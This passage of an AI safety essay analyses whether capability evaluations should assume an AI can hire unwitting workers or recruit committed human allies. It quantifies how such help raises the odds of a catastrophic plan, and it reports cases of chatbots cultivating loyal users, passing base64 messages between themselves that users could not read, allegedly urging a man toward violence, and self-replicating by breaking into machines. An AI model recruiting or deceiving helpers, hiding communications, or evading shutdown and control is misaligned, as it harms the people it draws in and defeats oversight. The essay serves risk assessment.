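| Several AI agents divide up the work | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Of the 20 combinations, Krook counts one in which the party is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on factors such as knowledge or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. This count makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is, because five of the nine concern the AI itself, which no court could convict in any scenario. The three "unlikely" verdicts also make the boundary between the second and third groups unclear.

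The worker's legal position matters for inability claims because it is the same whoever is behind the plan. If he doesn't know the purpose, he isn't guilty, so the threat of punishment gives him no reason to turn the job down. This supports assuming that an AI can buy unwitting labour at the ordinary price, without a premium for risk.

But Krook says a worker who suspects a crime and chooses not to ask may be guilty through wilful ignorance. If the AI's user has vanished, the worker may be the only person the police can find, which gives them a reason to look for a way to hold the worker responsible. Krook also expects that courts may eventually require reasonable care from people who take orders from AI agents, and he proposes strict liability (guilt without proof of intent) for risks that are common knowledge. Changes like these would probably make workers ask more questions, so it would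 be harder for an AI to buy help without explaining the purpose.

His argument is about liability, and it doesn't show that every dangerous plan can be divided up like this. Some tasks look innocent to nearly anyone, but others might look innocent to a courier and not to a trained chemist. If a plan needs a chemist's skill for such a task, there may be no way to make it look innocent to the person hired to do it.

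### What the assumption has to specify

"The AI can hire people" is too vague to test. With unlimited money and every skill available, an AI could commission a whole research institute, and its success would reveal very little about the AI. With ten dollars and one afternoon, it would hardly be better off than on its own. An evaluator has to settle at least five things in advance:

- the budget, and whether wages come out of it
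- how many hours people can work, and over what period
- which skills they have
- how many people the AI can hire
- whether the AI receives the money or has to earn it first

Market prices are a reasonable basis for the budget. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, almost the same as the median on RentAHuman. At $25 a task, $10,000 buys 400 small tasks. Physical work could cost much more once travel is included, as the rides in Cairo did.

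The number of workers and the total hours they work need separate limits, because how the hours are divided affects both secrecy and coordination. One person working a hundred hours learns the job and needs fewer instructions, but also sees more of the plan and is more likely to work out its purpose. If a hundred people work one hour each, each sees very little, but the AI has to brief and coordinate all of them. The two-worker experiment in Cairo suggests that coordination may be the harder problem for current models.

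The workers' skills are the most difficult assumption to set. In Cairo, the workers could not do anything that required training, so the model had to pay technicians for wiring. A sensible rule would grant any skill that a stranger can buy without explaining what it is for. This would include a driver or an electrician, but not a specialist who could not do the work without recognising its purpose. It would also largely avoid the problem of an expert helper who could carry out the attack alone.

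Whether the AI has to earn its money makes a large difference at present. Luna's shop has had sales but no profit. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes another agent, Cass. The mathematician Hannah Fry and a software engineer gave Cass email, social media accounts and a payment card. It designed a mug and opened an online shop without anyone showing it how, but made no money. If an AI like Cass had to pay its workers out of its own earnings, it could not hire any, and the paid-worker assumption would be equivalent to the no-help assumption.

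Evaluators should probably start by giving the AI the money to pay workers. If it still cannot carry out the dangerous plan, they do not need to find out whether it could have earned the money. If it succeeds, they can test whether it could have raised the same amount alone, but the safety case must then be explicit that it depends on the AI lacking money. That assumption is fragile because users routinely give agents access to their payment cards.

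### Objections and replies

Listings on RentAHuman drew a median of 29 applicants, which suggests that an AI could find people willing to work for it. Few people on the site appear to have been hired, but this was because few employers went on to hire, not because workers were scarce. The applications are only moderate evidence, since applicants might not have done the job properly, or at all. The assumption doesn't depend on RentAHuman, however. Luna found its painters on Yelp and its staff through Indeed, which have large numbers of human customers and will still be there if the newer site closes.

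Unreliable work is a more serious problem. If a plan has ten tasks and workers get each one right 80% of the time, the chance that all ten go right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An AI with a larger budget could give each task to three people and use whichever result was good. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of the three gets it right 99.2% of the time, and the chance of completing all ten tasks rises to about 92%. At $25 per attempt, the cost rises from $250 to $750.

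This works for looking something up or making a phone call. It works less well when a task can only be done once, or when the AI cannot tell a good result from a bad one. The Cairo workers made many mistakes that a second worker would not have corrected. Hiring more people also makes it more likely that someone will become suspicious. Workers' unreliability is therefore a reason to include realistic, error-prone workers in the test rather than leave workers out.

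The strongest objection is that an AI may not get past identity and payment checks. In every trial described here, people set up the access the AI needed. The testers supplied GPT-4's TaskRabbit login, Luna had a company's backing and a corporate card, and in Cairo the researchers provided the workers. When Cass tried to buy 50 paperclips with its card, it failed to get past the anti-bot checks and ran up more than $100 in computing costs. An AI that fails such checks may also be unable to hire a courier, even if many are available.

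This reply is good for an AI that has escaped with no money or accounts. The evaluator should test whether that AI can get through the checks rather than assume it has paid workers. The reply is weaker for an agent that a customer has already given a card and logins to book travel or order supplies. Krook points out that an agent with this access can message workers, fill in forms and pay them without further help. Such an agent is already past most of the checks, so a claim that it could not cause a catastrophe should take into account what it could buy.

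## The case for assuming committed allies

An AI does not have to pass an identity check if somebody passes it on the AI's behalf. A person who knows what the AI is trying to do and wants to help can open a bank account, rent a server and sign for a parcel in their own name. The ally assumption grants the AI a limited number of such people. Hardly anyone would knowingly help an AI cause a catastrophe, but a popular AI has so many users that even a tiny fraction of them could be quite a few people.

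### What an ally can do that a worker cannot

Unlike a paid worker, who does a task and leaves, a committed ally can lend the AI his legal identity for months and explain away an unusual payment if the bank phones about it.

A committed ally also keeps quiet. The AI needs no cover story for him and can show him the whole plan, so he can correct its mistakes, as the café staff in Stockholm did with the eggs.

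Access to restricted systems is harder to buy than labour. An electrician's time has a market price, but an honest employee of a water company won't sell his login for an ordinary wage, and an offer from a stranger would probably alarm him. An employee who wants the AI to succeed might share his login without being asked.

The ally assumption appeals to a developer because an inability claim that holds even when the AI has committed allies also covers paid workers, as long as the allies can afford to hire them. The developer doesn't have to decide whether a worker who partly guesses the purpose of the work still counts as unwitting, or revise the safety case whenever a new hiring site opens.

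### A small share of a large number

Suppose that one person in ten million would knowingly and persistently help an AI do something terrible. The figure is invented, but it shows how the argument works. If the AI has a billion users, the expected number of allies is

1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 100

Nobody knows what share of users would be willing to act as an AI's committed allies, but it would have to be tiny before a developer could ignore them. If each of N users independently has a chance q of being willing, the chance that none is willing is (1 − q)^N, or roughly e^(−Nq). With a billion users, a developer who wants to be 95% sure that there are no allies needs q to be below about one in 20 billion, which is less than one person in twice the world's population.

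No survey could establish that nobody would help an AI. If researchers offered 10,000 people a realistic chance to help and all of them refused, the usual 95% upper limit on the share who would help would be about 3 in 10,000, which still allows for 300,000 helpers among a billion users. Surveys about whether people believe AI systems are sentient are even less informative, because they don't measure willingness to act. Someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings may still call the police if it asks him to do something dangerous, and someone who thinks it is just a machine may help it because he hates his employer.

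The argument is much weaker for rare kinds of help. If a plan needs a skill that one person in 100 has, about one of the 100 allies would have it. If the plan needs one person with two such skills, and the skills are unrelated, the expected number falls to 0.01. The argument therefore supports assuming that the AI has an ally with a passport, a bank account and a spare room, but gives little support for assuming that it has a virologist with his own laboratory.

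The case is weaker still for insiders. If 5,000 people had useful access at an AI company, the same share would amount to 0.0005 expected allies among them. The true figure could be higher, since people who work on AI all day may have unusually strong feelings about it, but that would need separate evidence.

The AI also has to find its allies. Asking people at random would take about ten million requests for each ally, so it would have to wait for volunteers or pick out likely candidates. A popular chatbot is well placed to do this because people come to it and often tell it a lot about themselves, but an escaped copy on a rented server has no users. Even a popular chatbot may be unable to carry what it learns from one conversation to the next.

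### Why anyone would side with an AI

Some people might share the AI's aim. Someone who thinks that humanity deserves to lose control, or that machines would run the world better, could welcome an outcome that nearly everyone else calls a catastrophe. Others might care about the AI itself. Someone who has confided in a chatbot every night for years may want to help it whatever it is trying to do, much as some people would hide a brother from the police without approving of his crime.

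The two motives can overlap, but they would produce different allies. Somebody who shares the aim can judge whether the plan serves it, and may leave if it stops doing so. An ally who is attached to the AI needs no convincing about the aim, and would be harder to identify beforehand because he need not belong to an extremist group or hold unusual political views. However, his loyalty may be to one model and could end when the developer replaces it.

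Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control* describes a scenario from *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit that does not represent official policy. In the scenario, terrorists or "AI sympathizers", who see advanced machines as a stage of evolution, might give an AI the goal of preserving itself. Gizmodo considered such a scenario highly unlikely with the technology of the time. It also cited the linguist Emily Bender, who argues that such warnings distract from more pressing harms. The scenario illustrates why someone might help an AI, but it is not evidence of how many people have that motive.

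### What persuasion experiments show

An AI might not need to find people who are already willing to help if it can persuade others. The best evidence on how persuasive AI is comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders.

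| Human persuaders | How the researchers chose them | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | To represent the UK population | 8.2 |
| 87 selected online workers | Top performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | From a UK fundraising firm, with about 10,000 career conversations each | 5.9 |

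The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Afterwards, 43 of them practised with the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap from 6.0 to 4.1 points, though these figures use a slightly different estimate from the one in the table. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters' own, its advantage disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, so the advantage probably came mostly from how much information the AI could deliver.

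The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

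This is impressive, but giving 21 pence more to a respected charity is very different from joining an alliance. The participants made one decision about money the researchers had just given them. The request was legal, they had nothing to hide, and they did not know that they might be helping an AI achieve its goal. An ally has to accept a frightening aim, take personal risks and keep going after having time to reconsider.

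The effects also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again and gave those from the donation experiment another £1 bonus. About four and a half months after the conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. The AI's effect on political attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. An AI that spoke to someone every day might do better, but the experiments did not test that.

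Average effects are weak evidence about the rare people on whom the small-share argument depends. If willingness to help followed a normal distribution, about one person in ten million would be more than 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. A conversation that moved everyone by just 0.2 standard deviations would then increase the number of allies among a billion users from 100 to nearly 290. But nobody knows whether the distribution is normal that far out, or whether a conversation moves unusual people by the same amount as everyone else.

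Participants also found inaccurate claims about as persuasive as accurate ones and largely could not tell them apart. An AI might therefore recruit people more easily by lying about its aim. Someone who works enthusiastically for a noble purpose the AI made up is still unwitting, and an evaluator should classify him that way. An AI that can recruit many such people has less need of allies in the strict sense.

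### People who have already acted for chatbots

Sympathy for an AI is common and easy to document. Fewer people spend real time or money on its behalf, and fewer still would help it do serious harm. Only this last group matters directly for the ally assumption, so an evaluator should not treat everyone who likes a chatbot as a potential accomplice.

The clearest evidence of sympathy comes from the protests over GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI removed for most users in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o over the following days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, about 13% described relying on it (for instance, at work), and one user called it a safe haven.

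These figures are shares of posts, not of people. The posts came from 381 accounts, and as Lai points out, people may exaggerate their grief or anger for an audience. Many were also angry that OpenAI had taken away their choice of model, which is an ordinary consumer complaint.

Still, after the protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. In its later retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had done so after feedback from some paying users, who wanted more time to adjust their work and preferred GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, making the attachment itself a safety concern. Attachment was one of several reasons for the GPT-4o protests, and it is hard to know how much difference it made.

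When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, some users went beyond posting and planned street protests at its offices, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that others tried to build replacements. The #keep4o community (2026) issued a press release about a formal campaign, which continued after OpenAI retired the model. In May, the #Keep4o Community (2026) claimed more than 1,300 personal testimonies and asked OpenAI to restore the model or sell access to it separately. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a forum post, says that the movement also made a submission to a United Nations dialogue on AI.

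This is good evidence that some people will work for months to keep an AI model running, but it doesn't do much to show that they would break the law for it. Petitioning a company is legal and done openly, and most people who would sign a petition for a cause would not commit a crime for it.

Starting mainly in April 2025, Reddit users began helping chatbot characters that claimed to be sentient by posting long texts on their behalf. Adele Lopez searched hundreds of accounts by hand, possibly thousands, and described what she found in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) and later in CivAI's *Parasitic AI*. Most of the characters seemed to originate with GPT-4o. In about 30% of cases, the user and the character started a project together. Some spread prompts meant to produce similar characters on other people's accounts, or saved a description of a character so that it could continue on another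 company's model. Others campaigned for AI rights or published manifestos, often explicitly to get them into the training data of future models.

In one exchange, two chatbots communicated in base64, an encoding that people cannot easily read, while their users copied the messages back and forth. Lopez presumes that the users no longer knew what the messages said. If so, they were deliberately helping the chatbots without knowing what the help was for. She decoded some of the messages and found a schedule for social media posts, instructions for recruiting people, and a rule against violence. She also found plans for replacing human civilisation, which she considered very silly and not particularly realistic.

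Lopez's evidence is suggestive, but one person selected and interpreted the cases, and she doesn't know how many users never did anything of the kind. It is also unclear how much of the users' behavior the chatbots caused. A critic who replied to her post argued that the users may have believed they were helping sentient beings in trouble, which would make them misguided altruists rather than victims of a parasite. Lopez agreed that altruism played a part, but thought the chatbots had also given users an inflated sense of their own importance.

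The critic's explanation somewhat helps an inability argument, because someone who acts out of kindness to a chatbot might rent a server for it but refuse to hurt anyone. The evidence on whether helpers persist is mixed. After OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting such material and the other half continued. This suggests that many helpers are attached to one model and lose interest without it.

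The only alleged attempt at serious harm here comes from a lawsuit. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, sued Google for wrongful death. According to the suit, Gavalas came to believe that Google's chatbot Gemini was his conscious wife and that she was trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. In late September 2025, he went there in tactical gear, armed with knives, to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. The Miami Herald adds that the chatbot allegedly encouraged him to stage a "catastrophic accident" to destroy the evidence, and that the companies and places it named were real. No truck came, and he killed himself a few days later.

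Google said that it was reviewing the claims, that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence, and that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. The claims remain one side's allegations, and they concern a man who appears to have been seriously deluded. If they are accurate, at least one person was prepared to use violence for a chatbot without pay. That would not show that Gemini could use such a person effectively, since the robot did not exist and the mission could not have achieved anything.

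There is therefore less evidence for more dangerous kinds of help. Sympathy and legal campaigning are well documented, but the only evidence of help with serious harm is a single disputed case. This does not refute the small-share argument, which requires only that a very small share of people would help, but any number of allies an evaluator chooses will be an assumption rather than an estimate.

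### Limits on the help an ally can give

If an evaluator set no limit on what allies could contribute, every inability claim would be false. Even a chess program would fail the test if its ally were a competent virologist with his own laboratory. An evaluator therefore has to limit the help that allies are assumed to provide, much as nuclear security planners decide which kinds of insider to prepare for.

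The assumed number of allies should probably be well below the 100 in the invented example, because those 100 people would be strangers scattered across many countries, and most would never learn that the AI wanted help. An evaluator could begin with one ally and add more until the AI succeeds. Reporting that the AI "fails with three allies but succeeds with ten" is much more informative than reporting that it "fails with allies", and readers who disagree about the likely number can draw their own conclusions.

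The evaluator should cap allies' skills separately. The small-share argument suggests a rough rule of granting only skills common enough that a group of the assumed size would probably include somebody who has them. If a fraction r of the population has a skill, the chance that at least one of n allies has it is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With ten allies, this is about 65% for a skill that one adult in ten has, 10% for one in 100, and 0.1% for one in 10,000. Ten allies might well include somebody who can run a server, but almost certainly not a specialist in dangerous pathogens. The rule assumes that allies resemble the general population, so the evaluator should grant rarer skills if the AI can choose whom to cultivate.

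Money can change a result quickly, because allies can use it to hire people. If ten allies each contribute $5,000, the AI has $50,000, enough for 2,000 small tasks at $25 each. A single rich ally could contribute more than all the others combined. The evaluator therefore needs to cap the total budget. If the result is also meant to cover paid workers, the cap should be at least as high as the budget assumed for them.

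Access is probably the most consequential limit. One employee who can copy a model's weights makes very different plans possible than one outsider with a laptop does. The general assumption should give allies no more access than an ordinary member of the public has, because otherwise the whole result could depend on one improbable employee. A developer can then consider particular jobs separately, asking what the AI could do with a sympathiser on the developer's security team or at a company that synthesises DNA.

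A sensible assumption would also limit how long allies stay, because people's loyalty to a chatbot can end. A plan that needs the same five people for two years is less of a threat than one that takes a weekend.

All these limits are somewhat arbitrary, but leaving out allies is also a limit, since it sets their number at zero.

### Telling an ally from a misuser

A person who wants the same catastrophe as the AI could be seen as a criminal using a powerful tool rather than as the AI's ally, and developers already have misuse assessments for criminals. If this were true of every ally, the ally assumption would be unnecessary. An evaluator can check by asking who set the goal, who does the planning, and whether the person could have caused the catastrophe without the AI.

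| Case | Who set the goal? | Who plans? | Could the person have done it without the AI? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist asks a chatbot for help with a weapon | The terrorist | The terrorist | Perhaps, but less easily | Misuse |
| A sympathiser tells an AI to preserve itself, then runs errands for it | The sympathiser | The AI | No | Both |
| A customer rents a server for an assistant that is trying to avoid shutdown | The AI | The AI | No | Ally |
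| Gavalas, if the lawsuit is accurate | The chatbot | The chatbot | Yes, but he had no reason to | Probably ally |
| Users campaign to save GPT-4o | The users | Mostly the users | Yes | Neither |

A terrorist who uses a chatbot differs from a customer who helps an AI assistant with his server mainly in who has the goal and does the planning. The terrorist would look for another tool if the chatbot refused, whereas the assistant might look for another customer if this one refused. This difference affects which safeguards help. A filter that blocks dangerous questions may stop the terrorist, but it wouldn't catch the customer, because he only asks the assistant what he can do to help.

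The origin of a goal can be hard to establish. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports the family's claim that Gemini adopted a persona that Gavalas "had never requested or initiated". If that is right, the goal of freeing the chatbot came from Gemini. But chatbots also tend to develop whatever story a user seems to enjoy, and after weeks of conversation neither side may have clearly started it. An OpenAI employee said that many of the messages he received from people campaigning for GPT-4o's return were clearly written by GPT-4o itself. The model may have urged its users to protest, or they may simply have used it to write everything.

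When a person sets the goal and the AI does the planning, the evaluator should count the case under both misuse and autonomy. Counting it twice may overstate the risk a little, but that is better than leaving it out of both assessments.

Asking what the person could have done alone is useful mainly for ruling out cases where the AI made no difference. It can mislead when the AI supplies the motive. Gavalas did not need a chatbot to drive to a warehouse with knives, so a measure of uplift would show almost no contribution from Gemini. But according to his family, he would never have gone without it. An evaluator should therefore ask what a possible ally would have done without the AI, as well as what the ally could have done.

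## How each assumption changes which capability thresholds matter

Most plans to cause a catastrophe involve several steps, and human helpers contribute much more to some than to others. A courier can collect a parcel for an AI but cannot find a flaw in a bank's software. Assuming more human help therefore changes which of the AI's weaknesses a developer can rely on. It also changes where the developer should set its capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards or a new safety argument.

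### A plan as a chain of steps

Suppose that a plan fails unless every one of its n steps succeeds, and that success at one step has no bearing on success at another. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is then the product of the chances for each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In a hypothetical example, an AI has to plan an operation, write some software, break into a protected network, pass an identity check and install a device in a building. Working alone, it sometimes passes the identity check with forged documents, and very rarely tricks the building's staff into installing the device. If it has helpers, it also has to direct them.

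| Step | Alone | With paid workers | With allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the operation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Write the software | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Break into the network | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pass the identity check | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Install the device | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Direct the helpers | Not needed | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Whole plan** | **0.3%** | **9.7%** | **47%** |

Alone, the AI succeeds about 0.3% of the time. If it could always install the device, its chance of success would rise to 6.5%, but if it could always break into the network, it would rise only to 0.4%. An evaluator who assumes no help would therefore worry about progress on the device and the identity check, and much less about hacking.

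Paid workers make the plan about 30 times as likely to succeed, even though the AI manages to direct them only half the time. With their help, breaking into the network becomes the AI's weakest step, so getting better at it would help the AI more than getting better at anything else.

If the AI can break into the network only 2% of the time and none of its helpers can do better, the plan's chance of success with allies falls from 47% to 1.2%. Ten more allies with the same skills could raise that to at most 2%, even if they did everything else perfectly.

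In the same example, suppose a developer will accept at most a 1% chance that an attempt succeeds. If nobody helps the AI, the developer needs no threshold for hacking, because even an AI that could break into networks every time would stay within that limit. With paid workers, the AI exceeds the limit once it can break in about 8% of the time, and with allies, about 1.7% of the time.

### Where independence fails

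In practice, the steps are rarely independent. One ally might take the identity check, install the device and follow the AI's directions throughout. If he is reliable, all three steps probably succeed, and if he loses his nerve, all three probably fail. The plan's overall chance is 47% if the steps are independent, but it could range from 45%, if no two steps ever fail at once, to 58%, if all three always succeed or fail together. The ally figure therefore depends fairly little on whether the steps are independent.

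An evaluator should not put much weight on the 9.7% figure for paid workers. The three steps that involve workers have success rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Depending on how their outcomes are related, all three could succeed together as often as half the time or never, so the overall chance could be anything from zero to 32%.

An AI's own skills are related too. If evaluators underestimate a model's planning ability, they probably also underestimate its ability to write software. Their estimates may therefore all be too low or all too high, and multiplying them makes the final error larger.

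The rates are also based on a single attempt at each step. If identity checks are independent, an AI that passes one in ten would pass at least one of 20 about 88% of the time. But if it fails because it has no face to show on camera, retrying won't help. Evaluators therefore need to find out why an AI fails a step as well as how often.

A plan cannot succeed more often than its hardest step, even if its steps are not independent. If the AI and its helpers can break into the network only 2% of the time, a plan that needs the break-in can succeed at most 2% of the time. But an ally who works for the target and has a login could remove the need for that step.

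### Which abilities matter under each assumption

The same reasoning applies to the broader abilities that evaluators test. The ratings below are judgements about a typical plan, assuming that helpers have only fairly common skills and no special access.

| Ability | No help | Paid workers | Allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | High | Low if the AI receives a budget, otherwise high | Low |
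| Passing identity checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Physical work | High | Low | Low |
| Rare technical skill | High | High | High |
| Long-range planning | High | High | Medium |
| Persuasion | High | Medium | Low |
| Directing people | None | High | Medium |

The ability to pass identity checks still matters when an AI can pay workers, because people who will deliver a parcel may not be willing to open a bank account for a stranger. The ability to do physical work matters much less, since the AI can openly hire couriers and electricians. An AI that needs a rare specialist gains little from either kind of helper, so rare technical skill is the only ability rated high in every column.

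Planning still matters when the AI has workers because workers, unlike allies, don't see the whole plan and so can't correct it. The ability to direct people is unusual because it matters only once the AI has people to direct. In the Cairo lamp experiment, the model had two willing workers and still wasted much of their time, which would not have shown up in a test of the model alone.

Persuasion has a high rating under the no-help assumption because the AI starts with no allies and has to win over or deceive anyone it needs. Its rating is low when the evaluator assumes the AI has allies, since that assumption already supplies people the AI would otherwise have to persuade.

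### What the developers' thresholds cover

The main policies to compare with these ratings are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal obligations in California and the European Union. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version of its main policy, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

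| Developer | Autonomy | AI research | Manipulation | Main role of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Threshold for widely trusted systems with extensive access and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge | Threshold for replacing all its researchers or doubling the pace of progress | No threshold | Attackers, malicious insiders and users |
| OpenAI | Two research categories, plus exploratory tiers for loss of control | Thresholds for a strong assistant to every researcher and for full automation | No threshold | Malicious users |
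| Google | A tracked level for stealth and situational awareness | Critical levels for machine-learning research | Critical level for misuse | Threat actors |

The developers mostly sort risks by whether a person or an AI is behind them. OpenAI says its thresholds describe things an AI "might be able to help someone do" or do on its own. This leaves out things the AI might be able to do if someone helped it.

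Developers can be specific about the human resources they assume. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. Its threshold for misaligned systems doesn't similarly describe who might be working for the AI. That threshold already includes one affordance, the AI's access to sensitive assets, so adding human helpers would not require a new kind of threshold.

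### Words about human involvement

The wording of an autonomy threshold can determine whether a model that relies on human helpers meets it. OpenAI's research category for long-range autonomy covers a model that can carry out a long series of harmful actions "without being directed by a human". Someone who collects parcels on the model's instructions is not directing it, so a model that depends on such a helper could still qualify. The category also includes the ability to manipulate people when the plan requires it.

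OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks have two levels, High and Critical. The Critical level includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention". Read strictly, this wording would exclude a model that needs a person to pass one identity check. OpenAI used a looser phrase when it decided in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. *Path to Astra* says the model could find and exploit such flaws "without a person guiding each step", which would allow quite a lot of human help.

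The difference could directly affect a safety argument. Once a model reaches the High level in any area that OpenAI tracks, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment. That report can include the claim that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, and the evidence would be that it failed tests of long-range autonomy.

This claim is least informative about the models for which the report matters most. Suppose a model is good enough at hacking to reach the High level, and its remaining failures come from identity checks and physical work. It would resemble the AI in the invented example, which succeeds 0.3% of the time alone and 47% of the time with allies. OpenAI could truthfully report that the model lacks autonomous capability, but readers would learn little about what it could do with a few helpers.

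Google sets thresholds differently, by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defining each critical level as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model needs for them. It considers the risk from a model that reaches none of these levels acceptable, so the whole system depends on choosing the right capabilities.

That method works well for a chain of steps, but the minimal set of abilities depends on who else can help. If an ally can pass the identity check, the model doesn't need to. An evaluator who forgets about the ally would put too many abilities in the set, and a dangerous model might then fall short of the threshold only because it lacked an ability it didn't need.

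### AI research as a joint effort

For AI research, the developers already count what people and AI can achieve together. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. The model does not have to run a project by itself. The Critical threshold is full automation. One sign of this would be making a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping that up for several months.

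Anthropic's threshold can also be reached in two ways. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast and automation is a plausible reason for much of the increase. In the second case, the model may still rely on people for much of the work. Google similarly uses its own progress in speeding up research as evidence about whether a model has reached its research levels, and that progress includes the work of its staff.

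It makes sense for the research thresholds to be based on what an AI and a company's researchers can do together, because what matters is how fast AI research goes, whoever does it. Similarly, the harm from a dangerous plan does not depend on who carries out its physical tasks, so a threshold for autonomy could be based on what an AI and a specified number of helpers can do.

A company can observe how quickly its own staff work with a model, but not the people who might one day help the model cause harm. An autonomy threshold that covers a model and its helpers together would therefore depend on the limits an evaluator sets for the helpers.

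Research ability also shows why thresholds are better based on steps that ordinary helpers cannot do. A hundred sympathisers with laptops would probably add little to a frontier research programme, so a model that is bad at research would stay bad at it under all three assumptions. But a single rich sympathiser could make up for a model's inability to earn money. OpenAI's formal thresholds cover weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, which all involve skills that are hard to find in ordinary helpers. These thresholds are therefore more useful under the ally assumption than OpenAI's separation of users from autonomous models might suggest.

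### Manipulation as a way to get help

A developer that assumes no human help should pay particular attention to manipulation, because an AI that can recruit people makes the assumption false. Anthropic has no capability threshold for manipulation, although it recommends that a safety argument include evidence that models are not inclined to manipulate users. This evidence would not support an inability claim, because a model that is not inclined to manipulate people may still be able to.

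OpenAI removed persuasion from its main policy in April 2025. It argued that many of the challenges needed society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the blog commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi criticised the company for downgrading and excluding key risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* brings harmful manipulation back, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, sets no tiers for manipulation and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

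OpenAI's reasoning is fair if persuasion is the only harm, as in an election campaign, but it doesn't account for persuasion as one step in a larger plan. In the invented example, the AI is good at hacking and very bad at anything that needs a body or a passport. If it learned to recruit the right people, the plan's chance of success could rise from 0.3% towards 47% without any improvement in its hacking.

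Of the three companies, only Google has a critical level for manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes Google's definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the level as exploratory and as a matter of misuse. The level is thus mainly about people who use a model to manipulate others, rather than a model that recruits people for itself.

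Google's policy covers manipulation and misalignment in separate parts. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version merged misalignment with machine-learning research. Assessing a model that could recruit helpers for its own purposes would require both the manipulation level and the misalignment analysis.

The tests could still be useful. Google DeepMind measures people's attitudes, randomly assigns them to an AI with explicit steering, an AI without it or a comparison without AI, and then measures their attitudes again, along with their behaviour. Behaviour is more relevant to recruitment than a change of opinion. Tests for a recruitment threshold would also need to measure whether people complete tasks and come back for more, which one small donation does not show.

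### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has evaluated the parts of self-replication separately. In its early tests, models did fairly well at technical tasks such as starting a copy on a rented machine, but worse at passing identity checks and keeping a copy running for long.

A person with a passport and a bank card could pass the identity check for renting a server and help keep the copy running. But as with self-exfiltration from Anthropic, an outsider could do very little to get the weights out of the developer's network. If an AI fails at both steps in self-replication tests, the developer should therefore be much more confident that it can't steal the weights than that it can't rent a server.

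Some models can now avoid the identity check by stealing a computer instead of renting one. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports on a May 2026 study by Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. In the tests, models broke into a series of machines, stole login details, copied the model's files across and started a working copy. Some of these copies then attacked the next machine. Over about a year, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

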